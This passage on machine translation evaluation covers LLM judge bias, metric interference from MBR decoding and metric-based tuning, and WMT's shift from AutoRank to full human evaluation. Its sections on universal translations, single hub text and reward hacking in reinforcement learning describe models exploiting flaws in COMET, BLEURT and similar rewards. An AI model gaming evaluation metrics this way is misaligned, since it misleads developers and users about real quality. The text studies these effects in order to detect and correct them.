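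An LLM judge can bias such comparisons. In a test by Kim and colleagues on the 2026 data, GPT-4.1-mini ranked machine translations that people had edited 1.3 on average, and human translations written from scratch 13.3. The edited versions may be more polished, or the judge may favour wording that stays close to the source. Kim and colleagues had no human ratings to tell these explanations apart.

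When two leading systems are this close, the remaining option is to ask people, which takes more ratings than many teams expect. In Tencent's tests, ten professional annotators rated the same 651 Chinese and English translations from 0 to 100, and their scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. If these errors are independent, the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 22 points. A study with one rating per translation would then need about 750 segments to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap at the 5% level. It would need fewer if the same person rated both systems' translations of each segment, because that person's general strictness or leniency would cancel out.

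## Judging a system with the metric that shaped it

Comparing two close systems is even harder when the developers of one used the metric while building it. A high score may then mean that the system translates well, or only that its output scores well on that metric. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) define metric interference as using the same metric, or a related one, both to build a system and to evaluate it. The problem predates learned metrics; as they note, researchers showed in 2006 that tuning a system on BLEU does not necessarily improve its translations as judged by humans.

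An ordinary evaluation with a metric M computes

score = M(s, h(s), r)

where s is the source, h(s) the system's translation and r the reference. Under interference, a metric M′ has already influenced the translation, and the evaluation becomes

score = M(s, h(s; M′), r)

M′ can be M itself or another metric with similar errors. Interference is direct when M′ is used to choose among finished translations, as in QE re-ranking and MBR decoding. It is indirect when M′ affects the model's weights, either because it is used to select the training data or because it supplies the tuning signal. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more and tested one case of each kind.

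### Interference through training data

For the indirect case, they fine-tuned a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They drew the pairs at random or took those with the highest scores from COMETKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX, all without references. These are the results for English to Chinese on the WMT 2023 test set:

| Pairs chosen by | chrF | COMET | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
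|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 24.4 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 |
| COMETKiwi | 26.6 | 79.3 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.1 | 77.5 | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.0 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 |

Each metric (COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX) gave its best score to the model trained on the data it had selected. A developer who compared the three filters using only one of these metrics would therefore choose that metric as the filter. The selections had little in common. xCOMET and MetricX shared only about 30 of their 80,000 pairs, whereas two random draws of that size would share about 640.

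Filtering itself probably helped. Pombal and colleagues compared each filtered model with the random one on nine metrics, and 25 of the 27 comparisons favoured filtering, including most of those with BLEU and chrF. But no human evaluators judged the translations, so the experiment can't show which filter was best.

The results for the other three directions, English to German, German to English and Chinese to English, are evidence against a general rule that metrics favour their own selections. The model trained on COMETKiwi's selection had the best score in 26 of 27 cases, whichever metric did the scoring. For German to English, xCOMET and MetricX gave worse scores to the models trained on their own selections than to the one trained on random pairs. The selections probably differed so much in real quality that a small bias could not change the ranking. Interference through filtering therefore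 looks like a risk mainly when the filters are about equally good.

### Interference through MBR decoding

From a set of candidate translations that the model has drawn at random, MBR decoding keeps

the candidate c with the highest average of M(s, c, c′) over all candidates c′

If the candidates are a fair sample of possible good translations, c's average score against them estimates the score it would get against a real reference. Comparing twenty candidates with each other takes about 400 scores for each source text.

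Pombal and colleagues drew 20 candidates per text from Tower-v2-7B, a translation model from Unbabel. They compared MBR decoding with greedy decoding, in which the model simply takes the most probable next piece of text at every step. These are the English-to-Chinese results:

| Decoding | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
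| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 |

MBR with COMET scored 1.2 points higher on COMET than greedy decoding but 3.5 points lower on chrF. According to the gaps that Lavie and colleagues calculated from the WMT 2025 data, a chrF loss of that size usually means that people clearly prefer the greedy translations, while the COMET gain suggests that they prefer the MBR ones. At least one of the two scores must be misleading. The conflict was milder in the other three directions, where chrF fell by 0.9 to 1.3 points.

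Using an LLM judge as the metric in MBR decoding is no safer. For Chinese to English, selecting translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised the Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

### Why a related metric is biased too

Pombal and colleagues looked at single segments to see where the disagreement comes from. They first improved the system without using a metric, by replacing the 7-billion-parameter Tower model with the 70-billion one, both with greedy decoding. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction in more than 70% of segments. When they instead added COMET-based MBR decoding to the smaller model, the two metrics moved together in about 63% of segments, and COMET rose while chrF fell in about a third. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average.

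Developers who know about interference often choose with one metric and evaluate with another. Pombal and colleagues tested this by choosing with BLEURT and scoring with COMET. COMET scores were again too high for a given change in chrF, though by less than before. Both metrics are trained on similar human ratings, so COMET is likely to overrate a translation that BLEURT overrates.

To illustrate the possible size of this effect, suppose each candidate's score is the sum of three independent parts with equal spread: true quality, an error that related metrics share, and an error specific to one metric. The best-scoring of 20 candidates is then about 1.1 standard deviations above average on each part.

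| Measured with | Gain over an average candidate |
|---|---|
| The metric that made the choice | 3.2 |
| A related metric with the same shared error | 2.2 |
| An unrelated metric, or people | 1.1 |

In this example, the related metric removes only half of the exaggeration. The real proportions are unknown, and ordinary correlations between metrics don't reveal them. On the English-to-Chinese test, COMET correlated at 0.75 with BLEURT, 0.67 with chrF and 0.56 with COMETKiwi. chrF correlated more strongly with COMET than COMETKiwi did, but under COMET-based MBR decoding chrF scores fell and COMETKiwi scores rose. The proportions depend on whether the metrics make the same errors, and checking that requires human ratings.

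Pombal and colleagues used human ratings for WMT 2024 to compare Tower-v2-70B, which used COMET-based MBR decoding, against four systems that had not used COMET. They did the same for GPT-4. For a given advantage in human ratings, Tower had a larger advantage in COMET than GPT-4 did. This evidence doesn't depend on chrF, but it covers only English to Chinese, and Tower and GPT-4 differ in much more than their decoding.

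### Whether people prefer the chosen translations

A translation with an inflated score can still be a better translation. Pombal and colleagues cite four studies from 2022 and 2023 in which people preferred translations chosen with quality metrics to those from ordinary decoding. They also concede that lexical metrics may be biased against MBR decoding. They could not say how much of the disagreement came from bias and how much from real improvement that chrF did not detect.

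Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) used human raters to examine this question in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They drew 128 candidate translations per text from Gemini 1.0 Pro and chose among them with single metrics and with combinations of metrics. Raters marked errors with MQM in 400 segments for each of six directions: English to German, Hausa, Hindi, Malayalam and Swahili, and Chinese to English. The same rater judged all versions of a text.

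Human raters generally found no improvement over greedy decoding when translations were chosen with a single metric. In four cases, including MetricX for Chinese to English, the result was significantly worse. Raters found more errors in translations chosen with MetricX-QE, the reference-free version of MetricX, than in the greedy ones. But over a wider set of 14 directions, choosing with MetricX-QE improved the average scores on six other metrics from the MetricX and COMET families. Scores on COMET-22, BLEURT and chrF fell, so a developer's conclusion would have depended on which other metric they used.

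Kovacs and colleagues found that single-metric decoding tended to improve fluency and harm accuracy. In Chinese-to-English user reviews, MBR decoding with MetricX cut fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points per segment but raised accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one source text, a seller has not shipped an item yet and can do so in the afternoon. With MetricX or xCOMET, MBR decoding picked a fluent translation in which the seller didn't have the item in stock, an error with a 10-point accuracy penalty. MetricX compares each candidate with the other candidates without using the source, so MBR decoding can select a translation with a mistake that many candidates share.

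Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier human studies were more favourable to MBR decoding because older translation models left a lot of clumsy wording for it to improve. LLMs already write fluently, so the loss of accuracy now outweighs the gain. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by running an older model through the same study.

Combining metrics worked better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and kept the one with the best average rank. The most successful combination used the metrics whose licences allow commercial use, including MetricX, COMET, BLEURT and chrF. Raters gave its translations significantly fewer error points than the greedy ones, and the combination had the best result in five of the six directions. In the seller example, COMET and a COMETKiwi model had scored the false sentence low, so the combination ranked an accurate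 one first. However, a developer who uses a dozen metrics to choose translations has hardly any left for evaluating them.

### MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues leave the decoding alone and correct the evaluation instead. Their method, MintAdjust, estimates the COMET score that a translation would have received if COMET had not helped to choose it:

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use metrics to choose its output. In the main test this was Tower-v2 with greedy decoding.
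2. Score each translation with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
3. For each translation direction, train a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other four scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 small decision trees.
4. Compute the four other scores for every translation in the evaluation, and replace its real COMET score with the model's prediction.
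5. Average the predictions to get a score for each system.

Suppose a translation chosen by MBR decoding has a COMET score of 0.92, but ordinary translations with the same scores on the four other metrics have an average COMET score of 0.87. MintAdjust gives the translation 0.87. The method needs no human ratings, so it can be used in any language the metrics cover. But some of the four metrics share COMET's errors, so part of the inflation remains. And if COMET's higher score reflects a real improvement that the other four don't capture, MintAdjust removes the credit for it along with the bias.

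The test used human ratings from WMT 2024 in 11 translation directions. People had ranked Tower-v2 with COMET-based MBR decoding lower than the automatic scores did. Pombal and colleagues calculated SPA for the pairs that included this system, and then for only its pairs with three strong rivals, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Metric | SPA, all pairs with Tower-v2 | SPA, strong rivals only |
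|---|---|---|
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| COMET, unadjusted | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

Over all pairs, the adjustment made practically no difference, because a loss of 0.098 for English to Ukrainian cancelled nearly all of the small gains in seven other directions, which totalled 0.102. The gain of 0.007 among strong systems is also very small. It is based on only 32 system pairs, and reversing the order of one pair could change the average by up to 0.045.

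Pombal and colleagues also tried 18 versions of MintAdjust with different inputs and training systems. The best used only reference-based metrics as inputs and learned from all the other WMT 2024 systems. It reached 0.866 over all pairs, a more useful gain. However, they chose this version by comparing results on the test data, so it may do less well elsewhere. MintAdjust is a reasonable idea, but it still needs testing on fresh data.

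The table shows more clearly that the usual remedy, switching to a different metric, would not have helped. Unadjusted COMET, which was used to choose Tower's translations, still matched human judgments slightly better than xCOMET, MetricX or COMETKiwi did. Switching to chrF, which played no part in the choice, would have made the ranking much worse. An evaluation metric has to be accurate as well as independent, and none of the alternatives in this test was both.

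### Outputs that score well against any reference

MBR decoding can only choose from translations the model would produce anyway, whereas tuning can teach the model to produce translations it otherwise never would. Indirect interference can therefore do more damage than direct interference, although the filtering experiment might suggest otherwise.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, showed how far this can go. They first trained small translation models in the normal way on parallel text, then tuned them on one metric at a time with minimum risk training. In this method, the model produces 12 candidates for each source sentence, and training reduces

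risk = the sum over candidates of P(candidate | source) × loss(candidate, reference)

The loss is low when the metric score is high, so training moves probability towards candidates that score well.

For English to German, tuning on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The model began translating very different source sentences into the same German text, a garbled hotel review praising the location and the helpful staff. The most common version appeared 689 times for 3,003 test sentences, and a nearly identical one 386 times. The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was the single letter "a". Yan and colleagues call such an output a universal translation. For German to English, the universal translation for BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to the text, was the word "Mallorca!" repeated many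 times.

They suspect that the training data is partly responsible. Their English–German corpus contained many hotel reviews, so the model could easily produce such sentences, and BLEURT's own training data comes from similar sources. Tuning on BLEURT caused no collapse for translation into English. For English to German, tuning on COMET raised the COMET score by 13% and lowered the BLEU score by 15%, but produced no universal translation.

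Yan and colleagues found two remedies that worked. One was to mix the metric loss in roughly equal parts with the ordinary training loss, which rewards the model for producing the reference's own words. The other was to tune on BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET. With either pair, the model's translations were as varied as the human references.

COMET has the same weakness. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025), in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, searched directly for one text that would score well for every source sentence. They calculated the vector that gave the highest average COMET score over the 2,074 sentence pairs of a WMT 2023 test set, and a second network turned this vector into a Japanese sentence. They then went through the sentence piece by piece, trying all 250,000 entries in COMET's vocabulary at each position and keeping the best. This took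 under two hours on eight graphics cards.

The result is a meaningless string in several scripts. On the WMT 2024 English-to-Japanese test, which was not used in the search, it scored 79.1, compared with 71.4 for real translations by the older model M2M100. Its chrF score was 2.7. On the 2023 test it would have placed above six of the 16 listed systems, but Deguchi and colleagues had optimised it on that test.

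A language identifier or a chrF score would expose this string. The readable Japanese sentence from the middle of the search would be harder to spot, but it scored only 61.3, below M2M100. For an honest developer, the greater danger is therefore that training will drift towards such a string unnoticed, rather than that a competitor will submit one. The weakness is not confined to recent neural metrics. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (Caglayan, 2020) had already found that a single sentence, repeated for a whole test set, could get surprisingly high scores.

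Subtler weaknesses matter more in practice because the output still looks like a translation. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used MBR decoding to find such weaknesses, reasoning that the candidates a metric selects show which errors it overlooks. According to Yan and colleagues' summary, COMET was insensitive to errors in numbers and names. Tuning a model on such a score therefore does little to teach it to copy prices correctly.

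### Preference tuning

In preference tuning, the developer trains the model on pairs of translations, one chosen and one rejected, to make the chosen one more probable relative to the other. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, introduced a version called CPO that also trains the model to reproduce the chosen translation. They asked whether their translations had really improved or only suited the metrics better. In their experience, it isn't easy to produce translations that a metric favours without a true improvement, and some other training methods lowered the score they were meant to raise. Universal translations show that this reassurance doesn't hold for every metric and training method.

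Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, examined CPO more closely. For each source text they had a translation from the model being tuned, one from GPT-4 and a human reference. The one with the highest xCOMET score became the chosen translation and the one with the lowest became the rejected one. They tested the tuned model on translation from English into five languages:

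| Training | xCOMET | COMETKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| Ordinary training on the chosen translations | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| CPO | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| CPO without human references | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| CPO with only the model's own candidates | 92.87 | 83.47 | 49.11 |

With CPO, both neural scores rose and chrF fell by 1.8 points. The choice of candidates caused much of this disagreement, even though it looks like interference. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues removed the human references from the training pairs, chrF rose. A likely reason is that xCOMET often scored the reference lowest of the three candidates, so CPO trained the model not to write like human translators. This would lower chrF, which compares the model's output with human translations.

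In the last row, all the candidates came from the model itself, and the researchers adjusted the quality gap between the chosen and rejected translations. This version kept nearly all of the gains on neural metrics, avoided almost all of the chrF loss, and needs no outside system. But Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had no human ratings, so part of the 2.3-point gain on COMETKiwi could still come from errors that COMETKiwi shares with xCOMET.

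### Rewards in reinforcement learning

Since 2025, many developers have tuned translation models with reinforcement learning, in which each translation receives a score, called a reward, and the model learns to produce translations that score highly. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model raises the reward by exploiting a flaw in it. *RIVAL* (2025) traces these rewards from BLEU in early work to mixtures of rules and metrics, and to xCOMET rewards for individual words, weighted by error severity.

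A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several translations of the same text, and the standard version turns each reward into

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four translations get rewards of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.90, their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. If the rewards are 0.840, 0.841, 0.842 and 0.845, the advantages are the same. A difference too small to mean anything in an evaluation can therefore affect training as much as a meaningful one. Over thousands of training steps, the effects of a slight but consistent fault in the metric add up.

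*Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that when COMET or COMETKiwi was the only measure of quality in the reward, the model learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. Its score on that metric stayed high while BLEU fell rapidly. Copied source text is plainly a fault, though a fall in BLEU alone could have meant good translations in different words. The developers added BLEU and a format check to the reward. *CAT-Translate* (2026), on small models for Japanese and English, combines MetricX-24 with BLEU for a similar reason, because BLEU gives credit for translating specific terms exactly.

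Adding BLEU requires a reference for every training text and penalises good translations whose wording differs from the reference. *Mending the Holes* (2026) presents a reward that needs only source text, so it suits languages with few parallel corpora. A QE metric scores the translation, a second component checks that it is in the right language, and a third aligns its words with those of the source. The language check could catch the fault in the earlier Egyptian Arabic example. Word alignment can catch omissions, because a missing phrase leaves source words without a counterpart.

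*Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward with still more parts. Tencent's developers combined xCOMET with an LLM judge and added a score for important terms that match the reference. They also penalised repetition, because their models tended to repeat output late in training, which could make the training collapse. Each part addresses a known fault, so such a reward offers little protection against faults that nobody has noticed.

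Even a well-behaved reward can favour the metric it is based on. In tests on documents with XML markup, *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the largest gain in the text's COMET score came from a reward based on chrF, not from one based on BLEU. The developers call this reward overfitting. They could see it only because they measured the text with a metric that was not in the reward.

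That kind of check is getting harder as developers build their own judges. According to *Hy-MT3*, Tencent intended its LLM judge, TransRubric, to measure progress and guide development, and also used it as the main metric for the finished models. As a second opinion, the developers report scores from GEMBA, a judge with a different prompt and underlying model. Both judges scored the largest Hy-MT3 model above its rival Qwen3.8-Max on the overall average when both models ran without extended reasoning. But on translation among 33 major languages, TransRubric ranked Hy-MT3 first in all three groups of translation directions, while GEMBA scored Qwen3.8-Max higher in all three.

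TransRubric averages scores from two LLMs, one of which, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also one of the systems compared. With extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest TransRubric average, two points above the next system, but it ranked fourth under GEMBA. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier findings that LLM judges tend to favour output from their own model family, a preference that would produce this pattern. TransRubric and GEMBA differ in other ways too, so the gap is a reason to have people compare these systems rather than proof of bias.

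## How WMT has used automatic scores to rank and select systems

The organisers of WMT's general translation task have to compare far more systems than Tencent's developers did, and many entrants tune their systems on the metrics that the organisers are likely to use. Human annotators produce the official ranking, but there are now too many entries for the annotation budget. In 2024 and 2025 the organisers therefore used automatic scores to choose which systems the annotators would evaluate. For the systems they left out, the automatic ranking became the official result.

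### AutoRank in 2024

In 2024, 28 teams took part, up from 19 the year before. Together with the LLMs and online services that the organisers added, they produced 242 sets of translations, counting each system once for every translation direction it covered. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, ranked these with AutoRank, a combination of MetricX-23 and a 2023 COMETKiwi model. They chose two very different metrics so that each could make up for the other's faults. COMETKiwi doesn't use references, so a bad reference can't distort its scores, and MetricX, which did use references, should penalise fluent text in the wrong language.

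To compute AutoRank, the organisers first average each metric's scores for each system. They then place these averages on a scale from 1 for the best system to N for the worst, where N is the number of systems:

scaled score = 1 + (N − 1) × (best − system's average) ÷ (best − worst)

AutoRank is the mean of the two scaled scores, and lower is better. Suppose four systems, A to D, have the scores below. B's MetricX average of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from the best to the worst, which gives a scaled score of 1.75. Its COMETKiwi average gives a scaled score of 1.90, so its AutoRank is 1.83. The last column shows the effect of adding a fifth system, E, whose output is almost unusable.

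| System | MetricX (lower is better) | COMETKiwi | AutoRank without E | AutoRank with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.71 | 1.83 | 1.15 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.70 | 2.35 | 1.23 |
| D | 4.0 | 0.64 | 4.00 | 1.53 |
| E | 22.0 | 0.14 | – | 5.00 |

E stretches the scale so far that the gap between A and D shrinks from 3 points to about half a point, although their translations are unchanged. Every translation direction in the 2024 rankings had a system like E. For Czech to Ukrainian, 17 of the 20 systems scored between 1.0 and 3.0, and the weakest, CycleL, scored 21.0. Without the three weakest systems, the other 17 would have ranged from 1 to about 16, and Claude 3.5, in second place, would have moved from 1.7 to about 5.

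The size of these gaps affected which systems people judged. The organisers wanted 10 to 15 systems per direction. They excluded closed systems, such as commercial services, that fell outside the top third, and open systems outside the top two thirds. They also dropped every system below the first gap of more than 1.5 AutoRank points between neighbouring systems. In the example, D falls below this cutoff when E is absent and above it when E takes part, so whether people judged a system could depend on how badly another system scored.

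### Tower-v2 and the human ranking of 2024

Annotators judged 137 of the 242 sets of translations. Unbabel entered Tower-v2-70B as Unbabel-Tower70B, and the system chose its output by MBR decoding with COMET. It had the best possible AutoRank, 1.0, in all 11 directions. The human results come from Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. A rank range such as 2–9 means that the system's position could not be determined more exactly with the significance tests, and the ranks count the human reference as a competitor.

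| Translation direction | Tower-v2's human rank | Tower-v2's human score | Best system's human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 2 | 91.6 | 91.6 (Tower-v2) |
| English to Ukrainian | 1–2 | 89.8 | 90.5 (Claude 3.5) |
| English to Hindi | 1–4 | 90.5 | 91.3 (TranssionMT) |
| English to Chinese | 2–4 | 89.6 | 89.6 (GPT-4) |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 3–4 | 92.2 | 93.0 (Claude 3.5) |
| English to Russian | 3–5 | 88.1 | 89.1 (Dubformer) |
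| English to Icelandic | 4 | 80.2 | 84.3 (Dubformer) |
| English to German (MQM) | 2–9 | −1.9 | −1.6 (GPT-4) |
| Japanese to Chinese (MQM) | 4–8 | −1.9 | −1.4 (Claude 3.5) |
| English to Spanish | 5–9 | 88.9 | 93.4 (Dubformer) |
| English to Japanese | 7 | 89.7 | 91.1 (ONLINE-B) |

Kocmi and colleagues put systems in the same cluster when the tests can't cleanly separate them. Tower-v2 was in the top cluster of machine systems in eight translation directions, more than any other participant's entry, but it clearly had the highest human score only for English to Czech. For Icelandic, it was 1.3 points ahead of the next system on AutoRank, but annotators scored it about 4 points out of 100 below the best system. The organisers said this mismatch probably arose because they had ranked the systems with a metric from the same family as the one Tower-v2 used to choose its translations.

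CUNI-GA, a less prominent entry, shows the effect of a single metric more clearly. For English to Czech, it was fourth of 26 in AutoRank but only 12th of the 15 systems that people judged. Its MetricX average was 3.7, the same as for another entry, IKUN. Its COMETKiwi average was 0.726, the second highest of all, compared with 0.638 for IKUN. COMETKiwi alone therefore put CUNI-GA 1.6 AutoRank points ahead. Annotators rated the two systems almost equally, with 82.1 for CUNI-GA and 81.7 for IKUN. Tuning a system to COMETKiwi or a closely related metric would produce this pattern.

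### Five metrics and a new scale in 2025

The organisers kept AutoRank for 2025 but tried to make it more robust. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, it now combined five scores. Two came from MetricX-24 and xCOMET, which used references where they existed. The others came from COMETKiwi and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, both with the GEMBA-ESA prompt, which names the target language. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers used only chrF++ because nobody had established whether these five metrics work for those languages.

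They also changed the scaling to reduce the influence of very weak systems. For each metric, a system's average now became

z = (system's average − median) ÷ (best − 25th percentile)

with the sign of MetricX reversed so that higher is better. The organisers averaged z over the five metrics, then stretched the result to run from 1 for the best system to N for the worst.

The last step brings the old problem back. For the five systems in the earlier example, the 2025 method gives 1.00, 1.14, 1.23, 1.50 and 5.00, almost the same numbers as the 2024 method. However, it keeps the balance between metrics more stable. Under the 2024 method, adding E makes one MetricX point count 40% less relative to COMETKiwi, which could reverse the order of two systems on which the metrics disagree. Under the 2025 method, adding E shifts the balance by only about 14%.

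The compressed gaps mattered less in 2025 because selection no longer depended on them, only on the order of the systems. For each direction, the organisers first took the eight highest-ranked constrained systems, those with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters. They then added the highest-ranked remaining systems until they had about 18.

The organisers still warned that the ranking might favour re-ranked output, and they recognised that their remedy was limited. The learned metrics tend to agree with each other, so the five scores are not independent, and some participants had already used GEMBA-ESA as a reward in training.

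### Where people and AutoRank disagreed in 2025

The 2025 task covered 30 directions by the organisers' count, and people judged about half of them. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a Tencent model with 7 billion parameters, came first in AutoRank in every direction except English to Bhojpuri. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the human evaluation, reaching the top cluster in 14 of 16 directions. The table compares the two rankings in six directions, using scores from Kocmi and colleagues' 2025 findings. The last column shows pairwise accuracy among the systems that people judged, excluding ties.

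| Translation direction | First in AutoRank (human score) | Best system by human score | AutoRank position of that system | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | Shy-hunyuan-MT (63.2) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (77.6) | 2nd | 91% |
| English to Korean (MQM) | Shy-hunyuan-MT (−2.5) | Shy-hunyuan-MT (−2.5) | 1st | 87% |
| English to Bhojpuri (chrF++ only) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (94.9) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (94.9) | 1st | 84% |
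| English to Chinese | Shy-hunyuan-MT (88.2) | Algharb (88.4) | 4th | 74% |
| English to Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT (79.9) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (85.8) | 3rd | 74% |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT (3.2) | GPT-4.1 (77.0) | 10th | 40% |

AutoRank was useful for Icelandic, where the systems ranged from good to very poor, although it still put the wrong system first by a wide margin. For Egyptian Arabic, it ordered the systems worse than chance, placing Command A 15th when the human ranking placed it second among the systems.

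For Egyptian Arabic, the GPT-4.1 judge gave its five highest averages to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Command A and DeepSeek-V3, the same five systems that people placed highest, though in a different order. COMETKiwi gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.658 and GPT-4.1 0.534. MetricX and xCOMET also favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT, and because all five scores had equal weight, these three trained metrics together outweighed the GPT-4.1 judge. GPT-4.1 was also judging its own translations, so its high score for them would have been weak evidence without the human ratings.

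Tuning is the more likely explanation for Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead in most directions, because its training used xCOMET and GEMBA rewards, which are closely related to three of the five scores in AutoRank. For English to Japanese, In2x, which used MBR decoding, was second in AutoRank but 12th of 18 in the human ranking. Systems that use metrics can also rank well with people. Algharb also used MBR decoding and quality estimation, and human evaluators ranked it above every other system for English to Chinese. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best constrained system in ten directions.

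The organisers also checked another possible cause, that systems were copying the source text instead of translating it. They used COMETKiwi to score reference translations, source texts and mixtures of the two. References averaged 0.55, pure copies 0.23, and texts that began with a quarter of the source and continued with the reference 0.46, so copying lowered the score, as it should. They also found that the five scores often conflicted on individual paragraphs. In about 24% of cases, at least two metrics' rankings of the same system's translation differed by 60% of the field or more.

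Comparing the two rankings can't reveal every selection error, because nobody knows how people would have rated the systems AutoRank excluded. IRB-MT could have been one of them. It ranked 22nd in AutoRank for Egyptian Arabic and was evaluated by people only because the rules reserved places for constrained systems. The annotators ranked it sixth among the machine systems, with 51.9 points. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B had similar AutoRank scores but no reserved places, and their official results for that direction are still automatic scores.

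### Human evaluation for every entrant in 2026

The organisers then removed automatic scores from both decisions. In March, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate all systems, with no preselection by metrics. According to WMT (2026), the organisers would leave out only broken outliers, although they might also remove the worst unconstrained systems if they received an extremely high number of entries. They would not produce a preliminary automatic ranking.

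To make this affordable, WMT planned to have people judge every system at first but see translations from weaker ones less and less often, according to its description of the sampling method. Suppose 40 systems each start with 100 rated segments, the better 20 then get another 100, and the best 10 get 200 more. That takes 8,000 ratings, half as many as rating 400 segments for all 40 systems, and the top 10 still get the full 400. The bottom 20 get scores with about twice the margin of error of the top 10. A good system with an unlucky first sample could get fewer ratings than it deserves, but that would now depend on human ratings, which no one can tune a system to in advance.

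*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) gives the subtitle of the 2026 task's findings paper as *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*. "Contrastive" refers to the side-by-side rating method of *Contrastive ESA* (2026). In the metrics task results that *Hy-MT3* reprints, the best LLM judges matched the human ranking far better than COMETKiwi did, so an AutoRank built on them might have been better than the old one.

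But by 2026 participants were also using language models as judges to choose their output. Wu and colleagues generated eight translations of each text with Gemini 3.5 Flash and eight with GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.5 Flash then picked the one to submit by comparing candidates in pairs, using 142 calls per text. If the same judge had ranked the systems, they would have gained from submitting the translations it preferred. In a human ranking, they gain only if people share those preferences.

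Automatic rankings kept circulating after the official preliminary ranking ended, because participants still want scores for their papers. Kocmi and colleagues report that North Small Translate has a GEMBA score of 83.6 on the WMT 2026 test set, two points above the best rival system in their comparison. They disclose that the lead author is also an organiser of the task, and they avoided MBR decoding, but GEMBA had been used to help choose the model's training data.

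Tencent's figures for the same test set show how much depends on the judge. They cover 20 of the 23 directions and compare models running without extended reasoning:

| Model | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.88 | 81.28 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 85.86 | 81.60 |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | 85.63 | 81.07 |
| Index-Translate-35B-A3B | 81.66 | 81.53 |

Tencent's model scores four points higher than Index-Translate on TransRubric, Tencent's own judge, but half a point lower on GEMBA. The preliminary WMT rankings used one method for all participants and included a warning about its bias. Now each participant can choose the judge, so readers should give little weight to these scores until they can check them against the human ranking.

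### References without human translators

For 2026, WMT planned to use only edited or software-selected machine translations as references. The software-selected ones, called pseudo-references, are much cheaper than professional translations, but they require a method for choosing which machine translation to trust, usually a metric.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) built pseudo-references for 16 translation directions, including ten with no human references. Seven models translated 3,277 documents with up to five prompts, which gave up to 26 candidates per document. MetricX-24, COMETKiwi and xCOMET scored every candidate without a reference. The first version of the selection program ranked the candidates by MetricX and by COMETKiwi and kept the one with the best average rank.

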